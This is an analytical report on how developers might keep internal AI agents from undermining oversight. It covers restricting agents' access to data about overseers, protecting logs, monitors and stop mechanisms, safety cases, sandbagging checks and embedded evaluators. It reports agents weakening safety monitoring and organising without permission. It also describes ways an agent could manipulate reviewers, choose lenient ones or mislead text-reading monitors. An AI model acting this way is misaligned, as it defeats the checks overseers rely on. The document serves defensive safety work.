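An agent with access to the safety team's private channel could learn when the next test will run. A rota would show it who reviews changes on a Friday night, and a personnel file might contain material it could use to threaten an employee. Investigation records would show whether anyone suspected it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case system for the same reason. Least privilege would already deny most agents this access, since they don't need it to fix a bug.

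No developer or researcher seems to have proposed blocking agents' access to data about oversight staff as a separate measure. The nearest proposal is Anthropic's advice to compare what an agent can read with what the people it deals with need to know. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access, but this covers which employees may use an advanced system and does not address what the system may learn about employees.

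Current practice leans towards broad access. Once staff start using OpenAI's models for ordinary work, the models can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*. Access to Slack doesn't necessarily include every private channel. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a major change in risk, and at this stage it looks especially for agents that take data out of the company or send confidential information to the wrong place. This monitoring would do little about an agent that read a rota and used it without sending it anywhere.

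Even with a strict barrier, agents could still infer a good deal about their overseers, especially from the review history that a coding agent needs for its job. A company could withhold approval times and reviewers' names but leave the comments, which contain most of what helps an agent write a clearer report.

The developer could also assign reviewers at random, so that an agent gains less from knowing which ones are lenient. Suppose four of a team's 20 reviewers are lenient. An agent that can choose its reviewer can get a lenient one every time, whereas random assignment gives it a 20% chance. But if the agent can withdraw a request and resubmit it, its chance of drawing a lenient reviewer within five attempts is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so a resubmitted request has to go back to the same reviewer.

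This barrier would make overseers' work less convenient. In the closed channels, they would have to work without agents or use dedicated agents that kept their notes where other agents couldn't read them. A small safety team that already has trouble keeping up might reasonably apply the barrier to its investigations and unannounced tests but not to its routine planning.

### Write access to logs, monitors and stop mechanisms

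In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk*. Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI hasn't established whether the agents followed their instructions too rigidly or had some tendency to evade oversight. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it.

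An agent without write access to the monitoring can't change it, either by mistake or on purpose. The company has to log the agent's actions on a system where the agent can add entries but can't edit or delete them. It also has to run monitors and stop mechanisms somewhere that the agent's own code doesn't control.

OpenAI says it runs Codex's monitoring in the service that handles each request to the model, so the monitoring doesn't depend on anything in the agent's working files. A separate check called Auto-Review, mandatory for staff who use Codex, now also blocks attempts to disable the monitoring.

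OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a stop mechanism built on the same idea. Control Room is a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including training runs, evaluations and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns.

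Even an agent with complete control of its job's code could be unable to keep the job going, because every further step requires output from the model. Researchers also don't have to remember to build a stop function into each experiment. This design protects well against an agent that interferes with its own off switch, but less well against an ordinary program the agent has already started, which might keep running without further model output.

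The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitor orders the stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert had that priority, staff took much longer to stop the work than OpenAI intended. OpenAI now says that detecting internet access stops the work automatically.

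Keeping agents from editing the monitors doesn't prevent them from influencing what the monitors conclude. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of its internal monitoring in order: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. Most of these layers read text, so an agent with no access to their code could still mislead them with what it writes. The probes are less exposed because they examine the model's activity rather than its account of what it did.

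Another limit is incomplete coverage, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its workloads run without monitoring. It is working towards requiring a valid safety case for each category of workload. A safety case is a structured argument that the workload is acceptably safe, and it would specify the monitoring needed. The system would automatically stop any workload without a valid safety case, but OpenAI has given no date for this.

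OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and says that its stronger security measures have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a mechanism is designed to stop everything when it fails, its faults also cause company-wide outages. Engineers who lose a day's work to such a fault may press for an exception, and each exception removes some of the protection the design was meant to guarantee.

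### Evidence and decisions about an agent's own release

People formally make the decisions about releasing a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. Both reviews cover the safeguards as well as the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

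Stix and colleagues recommended a similar division of work between a technical team and a separate board, under which the people who monitored a system wouldn't also have the final say on its use.

These arrangements stop an agent from approving its own release, but it can still contribute to the evidence used in that decision. Before a model leaves OpenAI's isolated research systems, the company tests it partly by replaying records of earlier Codex sessions. Staff then use it for real work, and their experience and the monitors' alerts inform the decision on public release. If the same model sorts the alerts, summarises staff complaints or drafts the report on its test results, the committee will be relying on evidence that the model selected or wrote. METR's investigators had a similar problem when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, also helped to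 explain the attack.

No developer seems to have published a rule against a model preparing evidence about itself. Such a rule would prevent the most direct conflict of interest, but an earlier version of the model could still prepare the evidence, and the two versions might share training data and therefore blind spots. A model from another company would be more independent, but the developer would have to share its most sensitive test results with a competitor's product.

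Human staff can't completely replace agents here because there is too much to read. A compromise that would take less staff time is to let other models process the evidence but require a named person to choose what goes to the committee, with the raw results attached. Committee members could open any result that surprised them. They may seldom do so, but whoever writes the summary would know that they could. Outside assessors provide a further check to the extent that they run their own tests.

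### Two reviewers and one summary

Separation of duties usually means adding a second person. How much this helps depends on what both people read, and the difference can be large.

Suppose two reviewers must both approve an agent's request before it takes effect, and each approves 5% of bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad requests, or 25 in 10,000.

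If both reviewers instead rely on a summary that an agent wrote, the summary might mislead them both in 4% of cases. Each reviewer still errs 5% of the time overall, so each must err in about 1% of the remaining cases. If those remaining errors are independent, they coincide in only about 0.01% of all requests, which brings the joint failure rate to just over 4%. About 401 of the 10,000 bad requests then get through, 16 times as many as before, although neither reviewer has become less accurate.

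| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared misleading summary |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Both approve a bad request | 0.25% | about 4% |
| Bad requests approved out of 10,000 | 25 | about 401 |

A company could not tell the two situations apart by measuring each reviewer separately. It would have to count how often both reviewers failed on the same request. Adding a third reviewer who read the same summary would hardly help, because the summary would mislead her too and the joint failure rate would stay at about 4%.

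But if one of the two reviewers ignored the summary, read the actual change and still made mistakes 5% of the time, the joint error rate would go back to 0.25%. So only one reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent, but she needs to finish her review before she hears her colleague's opinion. Reading the change takes longer than reading the summary, and a hurried reviewer may well make mistakes more than 5% of the time.

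The same reasoning applies to the people who decide on a release. If all ten members of a committee read the same agent-written report, their votes may all depend on a single source of evidence.

### When agents build the safeguards

The main objection to this separation is that agents now do much of the work that makes agents safer, such as writing monitoring code, analysing test results and looking for security holes. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", and says this will let its safeguards keep pace with the models' abilities. Preventing agents from reading an overseer's plans or changing a monitor slows much of this safety research, but may barely affect agents' work on training more capable models.

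This worry is serious, and OpenAI's experience in the summer gives it some support. When the company tightened its research systems after the Hugging Face attack, it paused many jobs until engineers could move them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work had to move too. OpenAI put it first in the queue, which reduced the harm, but the episode still shows that strict security can delay the people it is supposed to help.

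An agent can work on a safeguard without having authority over it. For example, it can write a better monitor, test it on a copy of the system and propose it to a person, who decides whether to install it. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment so that engineers learn the environment's weaknesses. The models don't need permission to change the barriers for this work.

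Requiring human approval for changes to oversight systems is practical if there are few such changes. Suppose a company's agents make 5,000 code changes a week, 50 of which affect oversight, and two people spend an hour each reviewing a change. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 10,000 hours a week, or 250 people working full time. Reviewing only the 50 would take 100 hours, or two and a half people. No developer has published the real numbers, which would help settle how much separation is practical.

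Finding the 50 changes may be harder than reviewing them. A monitor usually depends on shared code, such as a library that converts records to a standard format, and hundreds of unrelated programs may use the same library. An agent that alters the library could alter the monitor without touching any file with "monitor" in its name. If the company requires approval for changes to everything the monitor depends on, the 50 changes could become 1,000. The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own fixed copy of the library and update that copy only after a review. This takes extra maintenance but leaves fewer changes to review.

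Another response is to have one agent do the job and a different agent judge it. In Auto-Review, Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, but a second agent must approve anything it tries to do outside. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The second agent reviews the other 720 and approves 713. After the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue in four cases and asks the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI reports that in practice, sessions stop for human input about 200 times less often.

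By April 2026, most of OpenAI's internal use of Codex's desktop version, measured by the amount of text processed, went through Auto-Review. Separation therefore needn't be slow, at least for routine actions. These figures don't measure whether the seven refused actions were the right ones to refuse. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewing agent catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", so it may miss some.

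Separate agents can learn the same fault in training, so human approval is most justified for actions such as changing a monitor, where an error would weaken every later check. A second agent's approval is usually enough for an ordinary network request.

Human approval is only as good as the reviewer's understanding of what she is approving. A reviewer who receives 3,000 lines of monitoring code from an agent may approve it because it runs and its description sounds sensible. She can test the code on recorded incidents for which she knows the correct result, and she can refuse changes too large to read. Both take time, and if the company doesn't allow it, requiring her approval mainly determines who gets blamed if the code fails.

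A company could avoid some of the delay by letting agents add alerts with only light review, which is fairly safe because a bad alert mostly wastes attention. Removing an alert, narrowing what it covers or changing who receives it could hide a problem, so a person should read and approve those changes before they take effect. Additions still need some limit, because an agent could bury an important alert under a thousand useless ones.

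## How a developer could show that its oversight would hold

A developer that has kept its agents away from its logs and its safety team's plans still has to decide whether those restrictions are enough to let the agents work. OpenAI plans to make that decision using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given use of a system is acceptably safe. The writers of a safety case start with a claim about one system in one setting, then split it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test.

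In an example safety case from Dassanayake and colleagues, the main claim is that the probability of a model copying its own weights to an outside server is below some limit, such as one in a million per year. The model might get its weights out by hacking or by manipulating an employee, so the safety case needs an argument against each. If it lists both routes but the developer has only secured its servers, a reader will see that the argument about employees is missing. But a reader can easily overlook a danger that the safety case doesn't list, and Dassanayake and colleagues think developers neglect manipulation.

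A developer could argue that the model couldn't manipulate staff, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. These three arguments are adapted from a general framework that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2024.

### Showing that a model couldn't do it

To argue that a model is unable to manipulate its overseers, a developer needs tests in which the model tries as hard as it can to manipulate people and fails. Training usually discourages models from manipulating anyone, so testers have to remove that restraint first to measure the model's ability rather than its reluctance.

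The developer can add indirect evidence that the model lacks a skill needed for manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues list situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). They consider this evidence weaker, because the list may be incomplete and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. A model with strong theory of mind but poor planning might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

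A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem when testing a model's ability to manipulate people, because hiding that ability from testers is itself manipulation. One check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks the ability should get steadily worse as the noise increases, while one that is holding back may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that no existing check gives complete assurance.

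In July 2025 they thought developers could still argue that models were unable to manipulate their overseers, since the models of the time had only basic knowledge of their own situation and struggled with long plans. That argument is much harder to make now. AI systems have since out-argued champion debaters, and about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission. Neither result proves that a model could manipulate a safety researcher, but in a safety case the developer has to show that it couldn't.

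### What 99% confidence requires

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest an example threshold of 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. A short calculation gives the number of trials this requires.

Suppose the model's true success rate is exactly 0.1%. It then fails in any one trial with probability 0.999, and in *n* independent trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. If a developer has seen no successes, it can rule out a rate that high with 99% confidence once this probability has fallen to 1%:

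0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

The developer therefore needs 4,603 trials without a success. A model right at the threshold would still have a 37% chance of failing all of the first 1,000. If the model succeeds once, the requirement rises to about 6,600 trials. Because the threshold applies to each task, a suite of ten tasks would need 46,030 trials even if the model never succeeded.

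A company can run that many software tests overnight, but these trials need people. If each session lasted an hour, 4,603 sessions would take 115 forty-hour weeks of participants' time for one task. A company could recruit that many members of the public, since one of the studies of political persuasion had nearly 77,000 participants, though their conversations averaged only nine minutes. Recruiting people who resemble the company's overseers is much harder, because the company may have only a few dozen overseers.

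Testing the same people repeatedly doesn't solve this, because the trials are no longer independent. Suppose one person in a thousand is susceptible to manipulation, and whether an attempt succeeds depends entirely on the person. Testing 460 people ten times each would produce 4,600 trials but only 460 chances of finding a susceptible person, and the developer would have a 63% chance of finding none. The developer also has to restart the count when it changes the model, unless it can show that the change made no difference to manipulation.

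A more practical study, in which 459 people are each tested once and none are manipulated, would support a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. The result would be more reassuring if the participants were easier to manipulate than the staff, but how much more is a matter of judgement.

Even the stricter threshold is far too loose to support the main claim alone. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of getting the weights out, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand attempts would succeed. To keep the risk below one in a million per year, the model would have to average less than one attempt every thousand years. The developer would also need strong evidence that attempts are rare or that something else would stop them.

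### Manipulating one's own staff

Dassanayake and colleagues say that researchers must follow standard ethical guidelines for human participants, and that this may rule out trials of blackmail, bribery and other coercion. Another AI system would then have to play the target. The work on teaching people to think like a language model suggested that an AI target may give in more easily than a person would. That would make the test more cautious, which suits a safety case because its test targets must be at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee. But an AI target may not give in more easily to every tactic. A model playing an employee has no marriage or career to lose, so its response to blackmail is poor evidence of how a frightened person would act.

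Milder tactics are also difficult to test on the company's own staff. An employee may not feel free to refuse her employer's request to take part. Warning her that the agent will try to manipulate her would put her on her guard, but without the warning she wouldn't have agreed to be manipulated. A company could ask for volunteers months in advance, run the tests without further warning and explain them afterwards. This is a reasonable compromise, though volunteers may be more confident than other staff.

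The company would have to keep managers from seeing who had given in, or staff would have a reason to hide their lapses, both in the test and in real work. It would also have to keep the results off any system its agents can search, because an agent that read them would learn which overseers are easiest to manipulate.

### Showing that safeguards would stop it

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to manipulate people and may try to, and shows that its safeguards would prevent serious harm anyway. The main evidence is a control evaluation, which tests whether the safeguards would hold if the model tried to defeat them. One team attacks the safeguards in a simulation of the real workplace, usually with a model trained to do this, and measures how often the safeguards fail. The developer then has to argue that real work would be no harder for the safeguards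 than the test was.

Dassanayake and colleagues propose safeguards that detect manipulation, disrupt it or limit its effects:

- A monitor reads conversations between agents and staff. The company also collects anonymous feedback and interviews employees, which might reveal a gradual change of attitude that no single conversation would show.
- A second system rewords an agent's messages to remove manipulative language, or questions the agent to find out whether it can support its claims. The company can also delete personal details about staff from the agent's memory.
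- Staff learn to recognise manipulation, and tiered access limits the harm that any one of them could do.

Each of these measures has a weakness. Rewording a lie in neutral prose doesn't make it true. Deleting personal details would also make an agent forget useful ones, such as that a reviewer likes to see failed tests first. And a monitor can raise more alerts than staff can handle. If agents sent staff 200,000 messages a day and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, dismissing them would take about four people working full time.

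The argument also assumes that the attackers in the test are at least as skilled as the real model. Dassanayake and colleagues expect this assumption to become hard to justify as models approach the level of human experts. In short conversations, AI has already been more persuasive than some of the best human experts. The developer would probably have to use its strongest model as the attacker, and would again have to make sure that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately holding back.

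Control evaluations have mostly tested code and actions. Dassanayake and colleagues note that control research has concentrated on agents that exploit weaknesses in software or write them into it, which made sense while agents mainly wrote code. Such tests are also far easier to score, because a program can check within seconds whether a planted flaw works and can repeat the test thousands of times without anybody's consent. But it cannot determine whether a reviewer approved a request because the reasons were good or because the agent had worn her down. Influence may also build up over months, so a test that ends with the task would miss it.

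In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK's AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week test. A control evaluation may therefore no longer support a safety case several months later.

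A developer could avoid the large sample and most of the ethical difficulty by assuming that manipulation works. It would ask a volunteer to do whatever an agent requested, with a dummy file in place of the weights, and see how far the two got before another person or system stopped them. The exercise would deceive nobody and could be repeated with people in different jobs. If no single employee could get the file out, it would matter much less whether an agent's chance of persuading one was 0.1% or 10%. The exercise would also identify the people whose agreement alone is enough to cause serious harm, which most companies would want to know anyway because an outsider could bribe the same people. It would not cover a whole team that had slowly come to see its safeguards as a nuisance.

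### Showing that it wouldn't try

A trustworthiness argument is meant to show that a model would behave as intended even if it could get away with manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues think developers will eventually need such arguments, because inability and control arguments both depend on limits to what the model can do. They say current evidence of trustworthiness isn't good enough, and would use it only to support the other arguments.

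Some of the evidence that oversight would hold comes from honeypots, simulated situations that give a model an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. A honeypot for manipulation might include an invented employee whose permissions would help the agent reach its goal. An attempt to manipulate the employee counts even if it would have failed. The Summit Bridge experiment, in which models found evidence of an executive's affair in his email, was a test of this kind.

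Honeypots need no human participants, so a developer could run 4,603 of them in a day. That many trials could show that a model rarely attempts manipulation in the situations the developer thought of, but they would show much less about other situations, and very little if the model recognised the test. Relying on the score is also risky. In Anthropic's work on blackmail, training on scenarios close to a test improved the score without improving behaviour more widely.

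Training records, the other source of evidence, may show that the developer penalised manipulation consistently and that the model did it less and less. But the records could look the same if the model had learned to hide manipulation instead. Researchers can look for signs of manipulative reasoning inside the model to tell the difference, though Dassanayake and colleagues don't consider such methods sufficient yet.

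It is hard to argue that AI agents are unable to cause harm, and hard to show that they are trustworthy, so a developer writing a safety case today would have to rely mainly on control. It could support the part about code and actions with tests, though it may have to repeat them often. For the part about agents influencing people, it could cite little except limits on what a persuaded employee could do.

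### Letting outsiders check the evidence

A developer writes its own safety case, so outsiders have to trust the evidence unless someone independent has seen it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while staff are using the model, and many depend on the company's procedures and norms. For example, nobody can tell from testing the model alone whether reviewers read what they approve.

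Anthropic and OpenAI both let assessors in during the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work would help attackers or competitors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's team has company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its August risk report but can't veto the new team's reports.

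OpenAI's terms vary between its four assessors. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's pilots, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
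| Access | "Employee-like" | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing based on staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

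OpenAI gave the assessors access voluntarily, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that it would be at "employee level". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise but praises its choice of assessors and the work they will do.

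Two of the restrictions matter more for the oversight of internal agents than they might elsewhere. Transluce can't publish its results on models that only OpenAI uses, which are the ones its staff work with before anyone else can test them. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it. An assessor would have to talk to reviewers to find out whether agents sway them, but a reviewer's private doubt about why she approved something may never meet either condition.

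Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It will also give all its findings, including those it can't publish, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

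Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. This is close to a safety case written by an outsider. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Manipulation of employees could come up in either project, but neither description mentions it specifically. An assessor would need little extra access to add the volunteer exercise described earlier.

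### What a redacted report is worth

The terms have already had one serious test, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

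A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland operations, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the full report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

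Redactions don't always do so much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The difference may lie in the subject, because evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is more valuable to competitors than a reviewer's error rate. Details of a safeguard's weak points are harder to publish safely, since attackers and perhaps the company's own agents could use them.

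When readers can't examine the evidence, they have to judge the assessor instead. METR says it is funded by donations, tries to avoid conflicts of interest, and discloses those that remain. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it doesn't depend on the companies for money. But the companies have provided the access and free use of models that it needs for its work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if it never takes a fee.

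Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The social ties are a weakness, though people who understand AI systems well enough to assess them are likely to know others who do. The lack of secure authority seems more serious, because better disclosure can't fix it.

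### The comparison with bank examiners

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, so a bank that dislikes the findings can't end the examination.

Bank regulators also rotate examiners between banks to prevent capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to share the outlook of the people being overseen. Capture can happen without corruption. An examiner who has spent years with the same managers knows how hard they work, hears their explanations first and may start to find those explanations sufficient. The Inspector General in the Hanssen case also recommended rotation for a senior counterespionage post.

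Rotation is harder to arrange for AI assessors. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and METR and Apollo Research already work with several of the same companies. A new assessor also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and a six-week pilot may end before they know what to ask for. A developer could keep the same organisation for several years but have part of its team replaced each year, so that the team always included both people who knew the systems and people new to them. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which might reduce the temptation to please a future employer but would not stop friendship or habit from influencing an assessor's judgement.

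Agents give a developer another reason to rotate assessors. An assessor who works at the company for a year leaves a record of her questions, objections and habits, just as an internal reviewer does. If she uses the company's devices and asks its agents to search files or summarise logs, the agents could influence what she finds, even if only by leaving things out. An embedded assessor therefore becomes part of the attack surface she is examining. She could reduce her exposure by keeping her notes and drafts on systems that the company's agents can't read, and by choosing for herself which raw records to inspect.

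### What developers must report

Reporting duties give regulators information whether or not the developer invites them in. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) compare the rules in California, New York and the EU and propose a single report format for all three.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have almost the same wording, both require reports on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Both also call for developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate when deciding to use a frontier model extensively inside the company. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company with a weak plan can comply by describing the plan and following it.

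The EU's Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it, although others must still show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must describe their security measures to the European AI Office. They must also guard against harm from insiders, including models that copy out weights or commit sabotage. Most American definitions of an insider don't include models.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. These deadlines suit a break-in or an escape better than gradual influence. If an agent spent six months persuading a team to relax its checks, the company would struggle to name the day the incident occurred.

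In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. OpenAI says its pilots fulfill its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, so those commitments evidently fall short of what Altman promised.

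### An employee influenced by an agent

Delaney and colleagues divide the risks of internal use into "autonomous AI misbehavior" and "insider threats". Autonomous misbehavior is harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative, such as sabotaging the training of its successor. Insider threats come from employees or contractors who misuse a model, steal it or maliciously alter it.

An agent could persuade an engineer to switch off a monitor by citing accurate figures on how much it slows her team, and then do something the monitor would have caught. The engineer would have weakened oversight without malice, and an honest-looking message would have made the agent's later misbehavior possible. The company could attribute the case to the engineer or to the agent, or report only the agent's final action and leave out how the monitor came to be off.

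The framework offers only partial guidance. Its key indicators for insider threats include defences against social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Its indicators for AI misbehaviour include permissions, monitoring and control evaluations, but not how staff respond to what agents tell them. A company could therefore follow the list and report in detail on how outsiders might fool its employees without reporting whether its own agents could.

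The heading a case is filed under also affects who learns of it. Delaney and colleagues consider the material on AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary, and would send the material on insiders to regulators in confidence so that a malicious employee can't use it. Confidentiality is sensible for vetting procedures and access lists. But if companies filed every case of an influenced employee under insider threats, the public record would leave out the cases in which people were the weak point.

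Some cases could fall outside both Delaney and colleagues' framework and CISA's definition of an insider. The framework covers only intentional or goal-directed risks and excludes failures caused only by a model's limited abilities. An agent that omits failed tests from its summaries out of habit has no clear goal, yet the reviewer who relies on those summaries approves the same faulty change as if the agent had omitted the tests deliberately. CISA's definition includes people who do harm unwittingly, so it would cover the reviewer, but it wouldn't cover the agent because it applies only to people.

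Regulators could deal with this without adding a new incident category. For any incident in which an employee granted access, approved a change or weakened a safeguard, they could require the developer to report what agents had told that employee beforehand, what information about the employee those agents could read, and whether anyone else had to agree. Regulators would then have the same facts whichever category the developer chose.
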